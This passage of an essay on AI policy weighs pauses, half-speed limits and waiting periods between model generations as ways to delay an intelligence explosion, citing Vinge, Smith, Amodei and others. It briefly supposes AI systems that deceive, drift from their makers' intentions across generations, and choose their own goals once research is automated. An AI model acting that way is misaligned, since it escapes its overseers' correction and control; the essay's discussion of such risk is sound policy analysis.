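| Half the pace throughout | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 | 4 years | 2 years |

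In the second row, the company loses a year and then finishes the last unit in three months, because by then it has four times as many chips as at the start. It also moves faster at the end than it would have without the pause, so its staff have less time to notice problems. A real delay would be longer than three months, since research also depends on people and on the results of earlier experiments. But a pause delays the result by its full length only if the number of chips also stops growing.

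Halving the pace is much more effective, since it doubles whatever time is left, even if progress is accelerating. If successive doublings in ability would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, they would take 24, 12 and 6 instead. But a rule that lets companies use only half their chips would not halve the pace for long, because companies keep buying more chips and finding better algorithms. The rule would have to keep tightening to hold progress at half speed.

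According to UNN, Anthropic has adopted another kind of limit, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to build the next ones, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. If a new generation takes three months to train, a 14-day wait makes each round at most about 16 percent longer, and a 90-day wait at most doubles it. The true effect is smaller because older models keep working during the wait. The rule would matter most if an explosion began and the rounds got shorter. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four rounds a year, however capable the AI researchers became, while a 14-day wait would allow up to 26.

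### Can anyone afford to slow down?

Vinge argued in 1993 that nobody could prevent the singularity if it was possible at all. He wrote that every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a law against it "merely assures that someone else" will get it first. Governments have kept people from cloning human beings for decades, but they didn't expect cloning to give their rivals a military advantage.

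Anthropic's history gives Vinge some support. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic once promised to stop training powerful models if it could not control them, then weakened that promise in February 2026. The company argued that one company's pause might not help if others continued. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that summer without waiting for anyone else. In November, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei says no accident prompted the decision.

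These delays were too short to test Vinge's claim. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a company leads by four weeks and stops for six, its nearest rival reaches the next level first, and the world gets there only four weeks late. The lead also limits the delay if all the American companies slow down together and China does not. At half speed, they would use up a nine-month lead in 18 months, and the frontier would then be nine months behind schedule, the same delay as if they had stopped for nine months.

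That limit is somewhat flexible, because the followers depend partly on the leaders. Smaller companies can train their models on the output of better models, as Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of doing. If the leaders slowed down, the followers would have less to copy. Export controls could also lengthen the lead. But a delay of several years would need China's agreement, or at least a sharp slowdown there.

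The first reactions were discouraging. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Later in September, the White House and China agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents. The hotline could help if an accident frightened both governments, but it doesn't limit training runs.

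Smith is a little less pessimistic than Vinge. He thinks people could slow AI down if they were scared enough, but doubts this would help much. If some level of ability sets off an intelligence explosion, companies will eventually reach it. Halving the pace might move the date from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent the explosion, and he does not believe anyone could achieve one. Once the explosion began, he argues, AI safety research would immediately fall behind, and the AI systems would choose their own goals.

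In his September essay, Amodei asks mainly for time to make AI systems safer, and says an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so researchers could not have studied those dangers in them, as they can now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) goes further and proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but he still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

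Whether a few years matter therefore depends on whether safety work done before an explosion still helps once it has started. Smith assumes it does not, but the first AI systems to take over the research would also train their successors, so their goals could affect everything that follows. If people used two more years to make those first systems trustworthy, they might not need to keep up afterwards. The extra years would help much less if each generation drifted a little further from its makers' intentions, and nobody has yet run enough generations without human supervision to know whether that would happen.

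Smith also argues that an explosion may be no more dangerous than the rapid, steady progress of recent years, which took AI from failing at simple addition to solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. This is hard to reconcile with his case against slowing down. He accepts that if progress is steady, slowing down might give safety research time to catch up. If steady progress is as dangerous as an explosion, that extra time would be useful even if no explosion came.

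A stronger objection to Amodei's measures is that they are voluntary and small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi complains that outside evaluators have not received the full access that companies promised, and that Amodei never says whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country joined it. His answer would show how much of his opposition to a pause is about China.

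If the forecasts made after METR's study are right, there is also less time than Smith's examples suggest. Zvi reports that the AI Futures Project now expects AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Halving the pace of progress gains five years if the threshold is five years away, but only one if it is a year away. Several people who moved their forecasts earlier, including Paul Christiano and the AI Futures Project's Daniel Kokotajlo, are now calling for a pause.
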